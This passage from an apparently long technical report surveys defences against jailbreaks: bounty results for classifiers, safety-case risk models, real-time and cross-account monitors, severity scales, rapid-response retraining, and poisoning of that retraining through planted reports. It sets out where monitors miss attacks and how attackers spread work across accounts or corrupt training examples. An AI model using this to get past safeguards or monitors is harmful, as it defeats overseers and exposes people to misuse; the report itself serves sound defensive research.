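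The two tests also differed in ways that this calculation leaves out. In the public test, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test, although in real use it could have updated them as attacks appeared. On the other hand, participants had only seven days.

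*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four later systems. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions that are at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
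| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for production, with a cheaper first check | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the production version, a check that uses very little compute examines the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk jailbreak they found took 30 hours.

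These are the best results in the table, but they come from the fewest attempts. If the production version were as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1 jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and testers would find none 32% of the time. They would find at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. Testers of the two later systems had bigger rewards, sample questions and more guidance, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the low counts. But Anthropic replaced some of the target questions between rounds, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

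The two-stage version shows how much the choice of testers matters. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. By the rule of three, the success rate is at most about one in 190,000 attempts, but this limit applies only to people like them. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

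### Making attacks too expensive

No realistic amount of testing can show that a system has no jailbreaks, but a developer can try to show that an attack requires more resources than the expected attacker will spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this argument for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system poses less than a stated level of risk.

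The example concerns novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered to cause large-scale harm. Testers then try to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour. The developer doesn't ban anyone during the test. A second team works out how much time an attacker would lose to a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total for every ban the tester would have received.

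The next step turns hours into risk:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × the average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who works for *t* days succeeds. The average is over the different amounts of time people are willing to spend. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs from *r*/*Q* days to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *r* is the number of answers the attacker needs, *Q* is the number they can use a day, and *E*(*r*) is the time they spend getting past the safeguards.

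Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can use three a day, so an attempt takes 100 days, and the safeguards add another 60. Ten people a year start an attempt. Four would keep going for 100 days, but only one for 160. If everyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 0.4 a year to 0.1. The developer then subtracts the successes that would have happened without any AI to get the risk that the model adds, and releases the model only if this risk is below a threshold chosen beforehand.

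Sharma and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process, the best rate any participant in the closed trial achieved. For a process with 20 steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. They say this is only an illustration.

Both calculations assume that the attacker must overcome the safeguards repeatedly. With a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) stops growing. If one day of searching found a jailbreak that worked for all 300 answers in the example, nearly all of the four people willing to work for 100 days would finish, and the expected number of successes would return to almost 0.4. A novice would need longer than AISI's experts to find such a jailbreak, but could copy a published one.

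Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model and say that some are false, though they think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They assume that attempts are independent and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A published jailbreak undermines both assumptions, because it helps many attackers at once and may tempt new ones to start. They also assume that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one, but attackers would probably drop the questions the guarded model refuses and look elsewhere for those answers.

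The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release to deal with published jailbreaks. Its testers search social media and may buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak. They chose illustrative parameters and assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attackers. If it did, the developer would have less than three months.

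The argument also assumes that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones. This assumption can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the configuration problem in AISI's retest of GPT-5.5.

The safety case works best for harms that take months of work and many answers from the model, such as making a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm or where harm follows within days, and they leave these threats for future work. In these cases, an attacker may finish before a one-month response begins to help. Prompt injection is a particularly poor fit, since a single success can let an attacker steal a user's data.

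## Detecting successful attacks after release

Once a model is public, the developer no longer chooses the attacks and has to find out which ones work. Classifiers may flag a conversation as it happens. Staff or software may find misuse later, in stored conversations or an account's history. Researchers, bounty participants and customers may report a problem, and someone may post a jailbreak online. The detection lag ends when the developer first learns of the attack through any of these channels.

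### Real-time classifiers

Classifiers that run during a conversation are the fastest way to detect an attack, because they can stop a reply before the user has read it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI scans conversations in two steps. A fast classifier decides whether a message relates to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the safety monitor described earlier identifies what kind of risk the reply poses and blocks the most dangerous kinds. The Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful reply is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check finishes.

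OpenAI tested the two-step system on difficult examples that specialists in biology and cybersecurity had checked. Some were borderline or probably dangerous conversations from real use, some came from OpenAI's own investigations, and some were synthetic examples of behaviour that had not turned up in real use. The table breaks down the overall recall figures given earlier. Recall is the share of these examples that the system flagged.

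| What the system checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's reply | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI chose hard cases, so the system probably catches a larger share of plain harmful requests. It may do worse on a new attack method, because OpenAI already knew about the real test cases from its investigations and had to imagine the synthetic ones. The company doesn't give the monitor's false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate users it flags to reach this recall.

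The two checks also appear to miss many of the same cases. If they failed independently, they would both miss about 5% of the cyber cases (25.1% × 20.2%), but the system as a whole missed 19.4%. Checking both the request and the reply raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points over checking the reply alone.

When a classifier blocks an attack, it leaves an alert for staff to study, but an attack that gets past it looks like any other conversation in the logs. A recall of 80% could mean that the classifier catches four in five uses of every attack method. It could also mean that it catches every use of four methods and never catches a fifth, which attackers could then use thousands of times without setting off an alarm. To find the fifth method, the developer needs a signal that doesn't depend on the same classifier.

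### Rare attacks and false alarms

False alarms can outnumber real successes in a scan, and the problem is worse in real use, where successful jailbreaks are much rarer. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which contain a successful jailbreak, and its monitor has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor would flag 80 of the successful jailbreaks along with about 10,000 other conversations, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would contain one.

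true alarms = 100 × 0.8 = 80

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 126 is real. If staff took five minutes to read each flagged conversation, they would need 840 hours to read them all. A false positive rate of 0.1% is not unusually high. The production classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 5,000 of these conversations.

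A second stage of review makes the task manageable. Suppose a slower, more expensive model reads only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real jailbreaks and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless conversations | Share that are jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 72 | 100 | 42% |

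Staff could read the remaining 172 conversations in about 14 hours. But the second stage discards eight real jailbreaks, and the monitor misses another 20. A developer can reduce the number the monitor misses by making it more sensitive. If the monitor caught 95 of the 100 jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 100,000 harmless conversations, and the same second stage would leave about 86 real jailbreaks and 1,000 false alarms. Finding those 14 extra jailbreaks would take about 76 more hours of reading, plus the computing for ten times as many second reviews.

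The second stage also has to use different evidence from the first. If both flag text because of the same chemistry terms, the second will still flag far more than 1% of the first stage's false alarms.

The false positive rate in real use can be much higher than the developer planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model. They set each detector to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran it on messages from real users. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these messages, depending on the model it was protecting, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the planned rate. The same overshoot in the example above would produce 23,000 to 54,000 false alarms, although the study did not test rates as low as 0.1%.

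Setting the detectors' thresholds on real messages instead brought false alarms close to the target, but the detectors then missed more attacks. With false positives limited to 1%, the best detector caught an average of 41.6% of attack prompts across 12 families of published jailbreaks. Small changes in the limit sometimes greatly changed how many attacks a detector caught. On one model, MTK caught 11.4% of one family when it wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless messages, and all of that family when it wrongly flagged 7.6%. These were small open-weight models, and commercial monitors may do much better. However, the attackers in the study did not try to evade the detectors, so detection could be worse against attackers who do.

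### Ten months of jailbreaks in 2023

Piet and colleagues tested how well detection holds up over time. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. The harmless queries are real messages to a public chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation. To create them, the team took 76 prompts from 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they randomly drew ten of these prompts, favouring those with many or fast-growing votes, and added a harmful request to each. Most of the remaining 900 or so came from online forums, and the team checked and relabelled them.

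They trained a detector on the first month and compared three ways of running it for the rest of the year. They left the first version unchanged. They retrained the second every week on human labels, which would be far too expensive on a real service. They also retrained the third weekly, but on its own labels for the past week's messages. The table shows each version's false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed.

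| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on people's labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

By the last month, the unchanged detector was missing 5.5% of attacks (at 0.1% false positives), while the one that retrained on its own labels still missed 0.3%. Retraining once a month worked equally well.

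Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise nearly all of the next week's. It also needed enough labelled data at the start. With one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never updated. Starting with one week did not hurt a detector retrained on human labels. Self-training also fails against completely novel attacks, because the detector never learns from jailbreaks it has labelled harmless.

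Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that classifies messages by their effect. It starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful reply. A language model separates the reusable part of the message from the specific request, and software tries the reusable part with ten other harmful requests on a small test model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. The team selected the conversations with a separate moderation tool from OpenAI because their own detector would have excluded the ones it had missed.

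At a false positive rate of 1%, this behaviour-based monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, so it was worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. It also missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, mostly because it does not flag attempts that fail. On two types of machine-generated attack that were not in the collection, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector.

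The retrained detector and the behaviour-based monitor also made somewhat different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and the monitor caught three quarters of those. Together, they missed 0.1% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1.1%. A 1% false positive rate would still mean about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, so the method is better suited to finding candidates for further review than to blocking messages automatically.

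These miss rates are probably lower than a service would see today. The traffic is from 2023, and 76 prompts account for about three quarters of the jailbreaks, so the detector saw the same wording repeatedly. The study covers only single messages that people wrote by hand, and it assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it.

### New attacks in 2026

More recent evidence suggests faster change, at least for some services. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to screen messages for its customers' AI systems. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to update the classifier to cover 15 new threats, nearly two a week. Some were new jailbreak techniques, and others were harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

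Training the classifier on one new threat gave little protection against the next. Ming and colleagues measured its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed attacks and wrongly flagged harmless messages. They followed six threats closely. On the last of these, the classifier scored 58 at the start and 69 after training on the other five. It reached 97 only after training on that threat itself. These scores are not comparable with the miss rates for 2023, partly because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the classifier.

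Sangfor also looks for new threats automatically. Software measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the classifier's training data and groups the most distant ones. Staff see a group only when it has at least 30 conversations, and they decide whether it is a new threat or a harmless change. This method can find subjects that nobody has reported. A rival system that looked for messages that seemed unusual missed two of the six threats because their messages looked like ordinary text.

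In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise a new attack method from a run of attack prompts. Their detector, Persist-3, compares the model's internal response to each prompt with stored examples of every known method. For each method *k*, it calculates *p*ₖ, roughly the share of the stored examples that are at least as untypical of the method as the new prompt. A small *p*ₖ is evidence that the prompt does not come from method *k*. The detector averages −ln *p*ₖ over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest average across the known methods, because one good match is enough to explain the prompts. It raises an alarm if the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

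Suppose there are two known methods, and *p* is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second on every recent prompt. The averages of −ln *p* are 0.7 and 4.6. The lower average is small, so the first method explains the prompts and there is no alarm. If *p* were 0.02 and 0.01, the averages would be 3.9 and 4.6, and neither method would explain the prompts well. Each decision depends on the latest 12 prompts, so an attacker who sends only a few may be gone before the detector can raise an alarm.

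Qian and colleagues tested this on 11 attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. Persist-3 detected the switch to the unknown method in 45.8% of the test streams. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that contained a single known method. Both had about 500 prompts from the new method to detect the switch, far more than most attackers would send from one account. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

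They also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2, an older open-weight model, to see what the detectors would add to existing defences. MTK alone stopped 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and another classifier, Prompt Guard 2, stopped 30.4%. Adding either new detector raised these figures by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming every alarm leads to a block. Of the extra prompts the detectors escalated, only 5% to 8% were attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

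The test streams contained only attack prompts. On a real service, a developer would first have to separate suspicious messages from the far larger number of harmless ones, for instance by examining one account at a time. The method seems most useful for alerting staff when an account already under suspicion does something new.

### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach a set risk level, first automatically and sometimes by hand, looking for signs such as repeated requests for help that its rules restrict. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person without affecting the others. OpenAI says it improved the ability of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to handle context from several conversations.

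Reviewing an account's requests together can catch a user whose individual requests all look acceptable. This review usually comes later than a real-time check, so the user may already have some harmful answers by the time the account is flagged. It also fails if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for misuse spread across accounts. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught cyber misuse of this kind only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The new monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups similar conversations from different accounts. When enough moderate suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the related conversations together. The new monitor caught the misuse about 30% earlier than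 ordinary monitors and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The team then spent two months attacking their own monitor and found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same attack from several accounts. The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while the example of 10 million conversations has about 100,000 for each successful jailbreak, so the results may not carry over to a large service.

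### The privacy cost of logs

A developer can't link related conversations after deleting them, but many businesses want zero data retention, meaning that their AI provider keeps nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without a record of normal behaviour. Under the rules for Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic deleted the data automatically after at least 30 days, unless a safety investigation or the law required longer retention.

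Logs also let a developer find past uses of an attack. In the earlier example, someone first used an attack on day 10 and the developer noticed it on day 24. With 30 days of logs, the developer can search for every use and see who received what. If it notices the attack two months after the first use, the logs from the first month are gone. With no logs, it can look only for future uses.

Customers in regulated industries objected. Some are not allowed to let outsiders read legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and many would have had to update contracts and notify their own customers before a new company could hold their data. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic changed course less than three months after launching Fable 5, announcing a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage,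 with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal while maintaining zero data retention.

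Both designs protect confidential material, but they may make new attacks harder to understand. A warning that a customer has probably been attacked is much less useful to the developer than the conversation, because the developer could use the conversation to reproduce the attack and add it to its attack library. Under Anthropic's system, the company may see the conversation only if the customer shares it. An attacker who used accounts at several companies would also leave part of the evidence with each. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain how it would combine that evidence.

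### Reports and public posts

Outside reports can reveal attacks that every automated system has missed, because a person has recognised the result as harmful. Sangfor learned of new harmful subjects mainly from its customers. A bank, for example, might notice that the classifier was allowing requests for help with gambling. At the time, the classifier caught only 43% of harmful gambling messages in Ming and colleagues' test. For new jailbreak techniques, Sangfor's staff also collect findings from their own red team, recent research papers and security forums.

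Reports from researchers and bounty participants often include a working example, so few of them are false alarms. How quickly the developer learns of an attack this way depends on the person who found it and on whether anyone at the developer reads the report. Barton-Cooper's message to SpaceXAI showed that a report may go unread. Criminals have no reason to report an attack that works. Bounties draw attention mainly to the harms that the developer pays people to find.

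Public posts show which attacks people are sharing, often with comments on how well they work, but they are noisy. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 distinct forum prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks and found that only about a third were universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were role-playing stories meant to produce explicit material from a poorly protected model. A developer therefore has to test a posted jailbreak on its own system before treating it as a successful attack. Monitoring public posts also misses attacks that people trade privately or keep to themselves.

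### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how often people use an attack as well as on the quality of the monitoring. If attackers use it *n* times a day and each use has a chance *q* of leading to a confirmed alarm, the average wait is about

detection lag = 1 / (*n* × *q*) days

If the classifier has a 1% chance of detecting each use of an attack (*q* = 1%), it would take about half a day on average to detect a popular jailbreak used 200 times a day, and almost two years to detect an attack that one careful person uses once a week. These estimates assume that each use has an independent chance of detection. If the classifier can't recognise the method at all, *q* is zero and the attack will go undetected unless another channel finds it.

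Requiring more evidence delays detection. If an attack appears twice a day in the traffic that Sangfor's software examines, its group takes 15 days to reach the limit of 30 conversations. A lower limit would shorten the delay but send staff more groups that turn out to be harmless.

Once a jailbreak is public, the developer may have many more chances to notice it, because people can go on using it for months. Piet and colleagues' detector performed only gradually worse without updates, which suggests that most jailbreaks in late 2023 still resembled those from early in the year. Part of this persistence comes from the simulation, though, which kept drawing prompts that had collected votes over time. Old jailbreaks still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, so attacks can outlast the models they were made for, but this doesn't show how many people use them. Developers could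 measure that use from their own logs for as long as they keep them.

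## Turning an observed attack into a fix

After a developer learns of an attack, how long the fix takes depends on how quickly staff can reproduce the attack, judge how serious it is, block it and check that the block works. They then add the attack to the library.

### Receiving and reproducing a report

A report first has to reach someone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google lets users flag a bad reply inside its product, but the form has no place to describe how they produced it, so staff would have to work out the attack themselves.

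Non-disclosure agreements can also slow repairs at other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic require them in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't require an agreement. Anyone can submit a finding and report the same jailbreak to other developers, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

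Staff then run the attack on the current system. Because a model's replies vary, staff need to try the attack many times before rejecting a report. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, 29 tries reduce the chance of wrongly dismissing it to below 5%.

Developers need to find out how much of an attack can change before it stops working. If only the exact wording works, a narrow filter may be enough, but if a dozen rewordings also work, the developer has to block the method. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a US think tank, recommends that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, do this centrally by reproducing each reported attack and its variants and testing them on models from across the industry. This would help developers whose models share a weakness that only one company has heard about.

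### The draft severity scale

Developers can't fix every jailbreak at once, so they have to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What assessors judge | Low score | High score |
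|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
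| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores places the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant a fivefold increase, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

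Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two examples of Anthropic's jailbreak ratings. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Assessors can set the final rating above the calculated band but never below it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings.

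This rule limits one kind of bias, since developers have a reason to play down jailbreaks of their own models. But developers can still give low scores on the individual axes, which also depend on judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the rating would both have been high.

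If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same output, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can already detect Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore rates CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first try. This doesn't break the rule against lowering a rating, which applies only within a single assessment. The later assessment starts from what attackers can do by then.

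Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools keeps staff from rushing to block help that anyone can get elsewhere, but assessors have to know what other models and tools can do, which takes testing and can lead to disputes. Poor safeguards at one company can also lower the rating of a jailbreak at another, because an attacker could get the same help from the weaker system. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new today may unlock something dangerous in the next, more capable model, so developers should still keep CJS-0 jailbreaks in their attack libraries.

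The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four components. Two measure severity and two measure how likely attackers are to find and use the jailbreak. Capability gain again limits the overall rating. A capability gain score of three means the jailbroken model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

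CNAS proposes also rating a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Neither Anthropic's scale nor the forum's has a separate score for this, although serious cyberattacks usually need long sequences of steps.

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses a formula that rewards attacks on many companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as

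score = 10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

*BV* is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, *BM* is the share of tested models it affects, *RT* measures how easily the jailbreak transfers to other subjects, and *FD* measures the quality of the harmful output. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A jailbreak that affects two of five companies and four of ten models, works on every subject (*RT* = 1) and produces output of medium quality (*FD* = 0.5) scores 6.1. The formula has no separate term for what existing tools can do, so a jailbreak could score highly and still be rated CJS-0.

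### Temporary blocks

CNAS lists several ways a developer can respond to a jailbreak, from patching that one jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more broadly, to restricting access to verified users or withdrawing the model from the public. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak's severity rating would determine how quickly the company responds. For the most severe, it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

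A quick, partial block can prevent most of the misuse that would occur while staff prepare a better one. Suppose people use a jailbreak successfully 200 times a day and a full repair takes seven days. Without a temporary measure, they would succeed 1,400 times. If the developer deploys a rough filter after one day, and it stops 90% of uses, the total would fall to 320, with 200 on the first day and 20 on each of the other six. A rough filter will probably also block more harmless requests than the full repair, which is easier to justify for a few days than permanently.

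### Learning from one example

Researchers proposed rapid response in 2024 because no defence had made a model completely robust. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence blocks whole classes of jailbreaks after adapting to a few examples.

A classifier trained on one prompt may learn little more than that prompt's wording. The researchers therefore used a language model to generate many variants of each observed jailbreak, which used the same strategy to elicit different harmful outputs. They called this step proliferation and compared five ways of using the variants to stop later attacks.

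| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrain a classifier that screens users' messages on the jailbreaks, their variants and harmless messages |
| Guard few-shot | Show the classifier the five stored jailbreaks most similar to each new message |
| Embedding | Represent the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and train a simple statistical classifier on them |
| Regex | Block messages that match text patterns written to catch the known jailbreaks |
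| Defence prompt | Add a short reminder to the message that encourages the model to consider the request carefully |

The benchmark covered six jailbreak strategies and three target models. Guard fine-tuning gave the best results. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on jailbreaks of the same kinds as those observed, and more than 15-fold on a second set that differed from the observed examples.

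Much of the improvement came from the variants. Without them, the average attack success rate against the fine-tuned classifier was 12% across both sets. With up to 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. Those attempts also roughly halved the success rate against the regex and embedding defences, but barely changed it for the defence prompt. Without variants, the defence prompt worked better than both the fine-tuned classifier and regex. A developer might therefore use a defence prompt as a temporary measure and switch to a fine-tuned classifier once it has enough variants.

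A more capable model can write better variants of an observed attack. Using the strongest model tested instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate that remained after guard fine-tuning by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven. Some variants were useless because the model failed to reproduce the original attack's strategy.

The 15-fold figure matters more for new methods, because the 240-fold reduction measures how well a developer can block the kind of attack it has already seen. Attackers who find their jailbreak blocked will change it, so their next attempts will be more like the second set.

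Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time before the update. A 240-fold reduction leaves a success rate of 0.25%, and someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. A 15-fold reduction leaves 4%, which raises that chance to 98%. The update would make misuse slower and easier to notice, but it would not stop a persistent attacker.

Even the lower figure may be too optimistic for a completely different attack method, which the classifier can learn only after someone has observed it. The researchers also note that attackers who understand the update process could design attacks to get around it.

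Rapid response can limit real misuse only if the developer discovers jailbreaks soon after people start using them and can test and deploy an update quickly. It also works better when each successful attack does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of answers. It helps if people try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as a swear word, before using it for something dangerous.

### Deployment and poisoned reports

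*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted this method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which the company described in May 2025. OpenAI has proposed similar systems in which AI agents do more of the work. The 240-fold and 15-fold figures come from a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show how well the method works in deployment against attackers who adapt to each update.

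The same study found that attackers can corrupt the classifier's training examples, causing it to block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. One protection it tested was a language model that inspected each reported jailbreak before the system made variants of it. This model wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine reports and missed 10.3% of the corrupted ones. Cleaning the flagged reports worked poorly because the cleaning step deleted the entire text in 35% of cases.

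The other protection was to write the variants with a model that Meta researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. In one test, this model ignored the planted material, and the classifier went from wrongly blocking 98% of harmless requests on the targeted subject to blocking none. The team expects stronger attacks to get past such protections. Before publishing the results, it notified the developers it thought might be affected.

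As a simpler check, a developer can run the old and new classifiers on the same large set of ordinary requests. A large rise in blocked messages about one subject would be a reason to hold back the update. This comparison would not reveal corruption that makes the new classifier miss attacks, so staff also need to retest it on harmful requests.

### Retesting and storing the attack

Rerunning the reported attack is a weak test of the fix, so staff should also try variants they kept out of training, especially ones written by different people or a different model. If none of 300 independent variants gets through, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate for variants of that kind. The person who found the original jailbreak could also try to get past the fix.

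Staff then add the attack and its variants to the library, with a scorer that detects when the attack succeeds, so that regression tests can check whether it works on later models. Recording the severity rating and the date of the fix also helps staff see how long serious jailbreaks remain unfixed.

Developers can also use a bounty's scoring method on their scan results. 0DIN's *JEF framework expansion giving back to the AI safety community* says that its scoring method now works inside garak and PyRIT, and users don't have to wait for either tool to change. 0DIN applies the same method to the hundreds of submissions it receives each month.

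### What a fix costs

Every additional block can also affect legitimate users. In the 2024 study, the researchers reset the retrained classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as many training prompts as before, but refusals of ordinary user messages still rose modestly.

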